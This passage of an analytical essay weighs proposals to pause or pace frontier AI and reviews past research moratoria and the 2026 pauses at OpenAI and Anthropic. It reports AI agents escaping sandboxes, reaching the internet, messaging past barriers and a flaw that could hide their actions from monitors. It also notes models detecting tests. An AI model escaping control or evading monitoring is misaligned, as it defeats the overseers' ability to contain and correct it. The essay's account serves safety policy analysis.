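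How well this works depends on the breakout time, the time a country would need to build a dangerous system after abandoning the agreement. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in place so people could keep using AI, and they accept that this shortens the breakout time. If members dismantled the chips and the chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose much of today's AI. The threat of punishment is also much more credible against a small country than against the United States or China, which would run the agreement.

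### Four ways to slow American companies

A government that regulates only its own companies can use simpler rules, since it can send in auditors and fine offenders. After the employees' statement of July 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The group wrote it in about a week and calls the proposals tentative.

Its simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, leaving none for training. Auditors would need to check only that the customers were real. A company could still store up training data beforehand, and its staff could keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

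The next option allows a little progress. Companies might have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable. Safety research often improves capabilities too, and a regulator would struggle to separate them, so the group would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%. A company that secretly used this share to get ahead would have to give its competitors the work it had paid for. But safety researchers may avoid studying their company's best methods if they have to publish them, so the group would start the safety research share at about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

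Alternatively, companies could train whatever models they liked but use only older ones for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months before. This would slow progress most if AI was speeding up research quickly, and would have little effect otherwise. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement is near would therefore have less reason to object. The public would also usually get a model before companies could use it to help build its successors. Auditors would have to decide whether each use of a newer model counted as AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do.

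The group considers a limit on risk itself the best option. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would require a weighted average of their estimates to stay below, for example, 1% a month. A company could meet the limit by using safer methods instead of slowing down, and it would have a reason to withdraw a model that misbehaved.

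This limit is far looser than it sounds. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be 30% (1 − 0.99^36). The group acknowledges that American aviation rules allow only one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. Assessors also have no past catastrophes to calculate a rate from, and no way to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk. Companies would press them for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The rules about computing power are cruder but much harder to abuse.

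The researchers agree that companies should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to slow down sharply now. Waiting for that milestone is risky, because companies may have already passed more dangerous ones by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached it. The researchers all support trying moderate slowdowns now, so that auditors can learn to do their job.

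### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the law would exempt smaller companies. Frontier developers would have to assess the risks when they began training a new model, when they began using it internally, and before they released it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model's abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release.

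ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that American regulation is heading towards longer safety tests before release, which would not slow development inside the companies.

Embedded evaluators would check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. The Indian Express explains that they would also report incidents and examine how the company trains its models, which could reveal problems that an outsider who sees only the finished model may miss. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, says the laboratories promised evaluators full access but have not given it, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports and tests will change much unless somebody can reject them. An unwilling company could write a report that met the legal requirements but revealed little.

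Diario TI reports that the speed limit's waiting period of 60 to 90 days would not apply to safety work. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also reports the 60-to-90-day period. The AI Futures Project's nine months would be at least three times as long. Lotz reports that Anthropic's 14-day version covers research aimed at making future models more capable. Two weeks is enough to test whether staff can tell exempt work from forbidden work, but it leaves little time to find a hidden fault in the model.

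To pace development, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. An agency would block a model that passed a threshold unless safety had improved to match. Thresholds avoid a weakness of caps, which is that the same amount of compute produces more capable models each year, but they make the agency rely on tests that models can increasingly detect. According to Diario TI, he proposes no values for the thresholds.

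### OpenAI's limits and the White House accord

Altman and Brockman's proposal of the same day also depends on capability thresholds. OpenAI would let the limit on superintelligence rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, which is a sensible place to start because every later check depends on it.

OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss per token, so a loss of 1.99 gives a perplexity of 7.3 and a loss of 1.94 gives 7.0. Two laboratories could report different figures for equally good models, because perplexity depends on the text the model predicts and on how its developer divides words into tokens. Diario TI reports that OpenAI calculates its figures on its own internal code, which nobody outside can check. A regulator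 would need to test every model on the same secret text, using a measure that does not depend on how the text is divided into tokens.

The proposal also does not give a value for the first limit, name a verifier or set a penalty for companies that break the rules. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's best argument for common standards is that it paused training in September 2026 without knowing whether its rivals were taking similar care.

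The White House accord of September 2026 is already in place but is the weakest of these arrangements. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of each company's board, and Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. No court can enforce it, so a company that ignores it risks only its reputation. At the other extreme, Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence but no rule for ending it.

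### How a pause could end

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich examined how countries might end an agreement that limits training compute. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them specifies the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit rules cover countries that want to leave early.

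He graded seven approaches to relaxing the limits by their accuracy, verifiability, sovereignty and precedent. Accuracy means the condition is met when AI has really become safe enough, even if companies try to game it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether it has been met. Sovereignty is how much freedom each country keeps, and precedent is how well similar rules have worked before.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
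|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body writes the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

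The grades are one researcher's judgment, but they show that the main difficulty is measurement. He rates only progress on safety as a highly accurate condition, and nobody has agreed how to measure it. One possible measure is a contest in which testers try to make a model produce harmful answers. In a study Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours on one system, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. A government that ended a pause on that result would have done so too soon, because several people succeeded in all ten within five days when the researchers opened the challenge to the public.

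Scher and colleagues would ask for more, such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agreement among experts that the methods work. But experts may never agree, and they could not check whether a method works on stronger models during a halt that keeps capabilities fixed.

An agreement can become permanent if it is too hard to end. Under international law, a treaty with no exit clause normally lasts until all its members consent to end it, so one country could keep it in force by refusing. If the agreement could end only after the creation of a global project that had to include a particular country, that country could keep the agreement in force by staying out of the project. Someone could even cause AI incidents on purpose to keep the limits in place.

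A pause could also collapse while the danger remained. If companies expected the limits to lapse on a known date, they could stockpile chips and data for a rapid restart. Because of this risk, the AI Futures Project proposes that countries destroy computing power if an agreement breaks down. Many treaties also let a member leave after "extraordinary events". The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave a treaty with Russia that limited missile defences. Scher and colleagues write that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the pause.

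A pause by the United States alone would probably end when China came too close to catching up. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it could no longer learn from their latest models. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the American companies. American officials would have to judge China's progress without seeing its unreleased models, so they might resume too early or too late.

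Finke recommends a first term of five years for an international agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one.

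This plan sensibly postpones a question nobody can answer yet, and countries may be more willing to sign an agreement they can leave. But an extension needs agreement, so a powerful member that wanted to resume development could refuse both the proposed conditions and the extra two years. The limits would then lapse even if AI was no safer. Under Scher's agreement, the restrictions instead continue by default until members are satisfied that the danger has passed. Governments would have to choose between these defaults before the pause began, without being able to predict how quickly safety research would go.

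## What pauses and moratoria have achieved

Past pauses in risky research provide some evidence of what a pause in AI development would achieve. Biologists halted some of their own experiments in the 1970s, and the US government stopped funding certain virus research in 2014. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own work.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

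In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would copy DNA from animal viruses inside bacteria. Other genetic research continued. The request had no legal force, but scientists appear to have followed it.

They used the next seven months to prepare a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Most of the roughly 140 people who attended agreed that work could resume if the precautions matched each experiment's estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, issued guidelines that its grant-holders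 had to follow.

The NIH did not approve a suitably weakened strain until more than a year after the meeting, so some of the promised protection arrived late. The guidelines also didn't satisfy the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts. It halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months while a board of residents studied them, then allowed them under slightly stricter rules.

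Later experiments suggested that the danger had been small. In one set of tests, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus rarely or never infected mice. The NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years. Nobody has traced an outbreak to the research, but this is weak evidence that the moratorium prevented one, because there might have been none without it. The biologists agreed on precautions quickly and loosened them as they learned more, much as Collingridge later recommended.

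Homeland Security News Wire credits Asilomar with helping to keep research from getting ahead of understanding of the risks, but doubts that commercial rivals would show the same restraint. It cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The biologists of 1974 mostly worked at universities on public grants and had little to sell. This was already changing, as Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the moratorium and one of the inventors co-founded Genentech in 1976.

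Berg's group could also name the experiments that worried them, whereas AI developers often do not know which training run will produce a dangerous ability. A pause on AI therefore has to cover a much broader category of work, most of which may be harmless.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made a deadly bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In 2014 American government laboratories had several accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax. On 17 October that year the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air.

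The pause lasted 38 months. The NIH initially stopped 21 projects but later let 10 of them continue. Other virus research went on, and the government asked privately funded laboratories to join but did not require them to. The pause applied to research abroad only if American agencies funded it.

Officials used the pause to commission a study of risks and benefits and to write new rules. The consultants who did the study could compare some experiments with others, but they had too little data on laboratory accidents to say how likely a disaster was. In 2016 an advisory board concluded that only a small part of the research needed extra oversight. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department published a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them.

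The pause thus ended because officials had written a procedure, and nobody had to show that laboratories had become safer. Over the following five years, the department's reviewers examined only a handful of projects. Very little research may have been dangerous enough to need review, but critics believed the definition was too narrow. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had replaced the policy.

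The American government could impose this pause easily because it was funding the research. Investors and customers fund frontier AI, so a government would have to pass a law or use existing powers over the companies to pause it. The case is otherwise quite similar to that of AI. Officials could not measure the risk at the start and still could not three years later, which shows that even a long pause does not produce evidence unless somebody collects it.

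### What AI companies halted in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic began to halt some of their work in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic described its pause in a post on 31 August. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw both pauses as a direct result of the employees' statement of July. One of them, Roon, a popular commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, added that companies should act proactively next time. The attack seems at least as likely a cause, because OpenAI needed to repair the faults the attack had exposed, whatever its employees thought about pacing.

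| Company | Dates | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From 7 August 2026 | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Work that met them | Not stated |
| OpenAI | August 2026, announced on the 18th | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The launch of Astra, which began on 3 September | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
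| Anthropic | Summer 2026, announced on 31 August | Outside tests of hacking skill, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | The launch of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their internal use with tools | Tests in which agents attacked OpenAI's own defences | 11 days |
| Anthropic | November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Pre-training of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks |

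Reuters reported the 7 August restriction, and OpenAI gave the later August dates in a post called "Path to Astra". None of these halts covered a whole company's research. The two companies did not coordinate them, although Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting in September Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories.

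The companies also held back finished models. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Zuckerberg said the same month that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic has postponed the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse. Such delays protect the public from misuse but do little about accidents inside a laboratory.

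### What OpenAI did in eleven days

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models in September after one of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce this until 23 October. For three weeks, outsiders could not have known from the company that the pause had ended.

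The main work was an exercise in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments. The agents got out of their sandboxes, spread from one system to another and went online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They also exchanged messages despite barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI fixed the flaws, restricted its network further, and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down.

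The exercise also helped people outside the company. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by popular web software, and could have let an attacker run code on other people's computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the danger.

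OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitoring systems detecting them. This claim is fairly modest, because it doesn't rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. Detection may not be enough, since the September run allegedly continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the escape. Better shutdown systems address this weakness directly, but OpenAI has not published how quickly they work.

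Outside checks have been limited. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses they had found during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither organisation had verified this.

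During the pause, OpenAI also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on the framework. Training resumed three days after publication, so the company probably restarted without a full safety case.

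### What Anthropic is doing with six weeks

Amodei says Anthropic delayed its next AI model to protect its model weights better against theft and to improve the new model's alignment before starting to train it. Lotz reports that the delay was not a response to an incident. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as promising to extend the delay if Anthropic is "not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January.

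The company has moved dozens of technical staff from training and running models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that these include some of its senior technical leaders. This is a better use of a delay than waiting, since in Gan's model a pause reduces the risk much further if the developer moves resources from capability research to safety research.

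Anthropic has also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is still replacing outside software with its own, much of it written with Claude's help, and improving its training data and the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Before using new algorithms in training, it is also assessing whether they would make models harder to monitor.

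The figure of 18,000 shows that staff were busy, but it doesn't measure how serious the issues were or how many are left. Software engineers sometimes estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search independently. For example, if one team finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists, then the second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. That suggests its 80 flaws are about 40% of the total, which would be about 200. Together the teams found 140, so about 60 remain. The true number is usually higher because some flaws are harder for everyone to find. Anthropic could publish an estimate like this without revealing the flaws themselves.

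### Whether the risk fell

The repairs at OpenAI are the best evidence that a pause in AI has reduced a danger, because they fixed flaws that agents had used to escape in tests. But the company might have made the same repairs without pausing its training. Researchers can't isolate the pause's effect because they have no similar company that had the same problems and kept training to compare with OpenAI.

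The August pause gives rough evidence of how long the benefits last. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August after strengthening its controls, and another agent escaped on 20 September. More agents might have escaped without the August work, but the September exercise revealed many more weaknesses, so two weeks and a first round of repairs were clearly not enough.

Counting incidents before and after a pause would not settle the question either, because companies usually improve their monitoring at the same time. Suppose agents break out ten times a month and the monitors catch half of these cases. If a pause cuts breakouts to six a month but improved monitors catch 90% of them, the company will record an increase from 5 to 5.4, although the real number fell by 40%. To compare the two periods fairly, the company would need to run the new monitors on its old records. OpenAI has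 been reviewing past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it has not published rates that would allow such a comparison.

The pauses were also probably too short to reduce the larger risks much. In Gan's main example, a year without progress in capabilities lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. By the same formula, six weeks would lower it to 71%, and 11 days to 74%. Even these small reductions assume that capabilities stop improving completely. But Anthropic has delayed only pre-training, and the AI Futures Project expects a delay like that to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

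This comparison is slightly unfair to the companies, because they had narrower aims. OpenAI wanted to stop agents from escaping and Anthropic wants to prevent theft, and a few weeks can be enough to repair a network or set up a secure cluster. The pauses are reasonable evidence that companies can stop long enough to fix known faults, but almost no evidence about whether a pause would solve alignment, since nobody has stopped long enough to try.

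Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's delay comes from the company. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside saw the original date for pre-training or will see it start. Anthropic's investor prospectus, filed on 26 October, offers some support, because it already said that the company had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences. The embedded evaluators could also confirm the dates, but this would help the public only if Anthropic let them publish what they saw.

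### What competitors did in the meantime

OpenAI's competitors kept bringing out new models during its pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on 30 September, the day before the pause ended, though it restricted access at first, as 9to5Google reported. Artificial Analysis, which compares models on a range of tests, scored Opus 5.5 at 58 in late September. GPT-6 Astra had shared the lead at 53 earlier that month.

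OpenAI's pause cannot have caused this change, because both rivals had trained their models before it began. The pause probably had little effect on OpenAI's own progress too. The best scores on Epoch AI's index rise by about 14 points a year, so a company that made no progress for 11 days would fall about 0.4 points behind, and one that made none for six weeks would fall about 1.6 points behind. OpenAI says it paused "at a real competitive cost", but has not quantified it. Shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra may have hurt OpenAI more than pausing training, since it left customers with an older model while rivals offered newer ones.

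Anthropic's Amodei argues that a six-week delay is substantial because the top American laboratories are usually within a few months of each other and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But the delay would use up that much of it only if Anthropic's overall progress slowed by the full six weeks, and continuing research at a smaller scale will recover some of the time.

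Minyang Jiang of the lending company Credibly told PYMNTS that pulling back would only mean losing ground to whoever continues. These cases don't show whether she is right. Nobody reported that a rival slowed down because OpenAI had, but 11 days was hardly long enough for one to respond.

### Who benefits from slowing down

Critics suspect that AI companies slow down when it suits their finances. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that new models cost billions of dollars to train, while most business customers do not use the most advanced ones. A laboratory preparing to sell shares can therefore improve its profits by selling the models it already has. She also thinks that talk of a slowdown invites regulation of open-weight and Chinese models, which are cheaper.

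PYMNTS also cites figures from the payments company Ramp that weaken her point about customers. In those figures, the top 1% of businesses account for the vast majority of what companies spend on AI models. If these heavy users would switch to a rival for a better model, a laboratory that falls behind could lose much of its income even though the typical customer would not notice.

OpenAI did have a more immediate reason to train less. Siddiqui reports that in September, while the company was considering a slowdown, demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity, and it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company short of chips gives up less by pausing training than one with chips to spare, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this during its 11-day pause in September, and so short a pause would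 not have relieved a shortage for long.

Anthropic's timing has attracted more suspicion. It went public on 19 November, raising about $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so a rise of that size is worth nearly $200 billion.

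The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced many funds to buy them. Investors who had read the prospectus had also known about the delay for a month, so the price should already have reflected it. The rise does suggest that investors were not alarmed. Tech Trenches also observes that Anthropic kept releasing the models it sells. It released updates to Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

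The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's treatment of Mythos. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company held the model back for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control. Amodei wrote that the wait, from February to June, probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The model was finished and customers would have paid for it, and Anthropic held it back months before selling shares. However, the estimate of the lost lead again comes from Amodei, and a company might also hold back a model that is good at hacking because it fears being blamed for the damage. thezvi concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and at other times had little choice.

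Others object less to the pauses than to the laws that Anthropic wants alongside them. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) recalls that David Sacks accused the company in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which a leading firm shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly in private, but people are arguing about AI rules in public and are already wary of the industry. His reply is reasonable about the public debate, but the leaked draft shows that some of the work on the rules was done in private.

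The flaws that OpenAI fixed were dangerous, and commercial motives for stopping do not make the repairs less effective. Motives matter more for predicting what companies will do next. If they stop mainly when chips are scarce or after an embarrassing breach, they may well keep going when a pause would be expensive and nothing has visibly gone wrong. Anthropic will face something close to that choice in January, when it must decide whether its safety work is good enough to begin training while its new shareholders wait for the next model.
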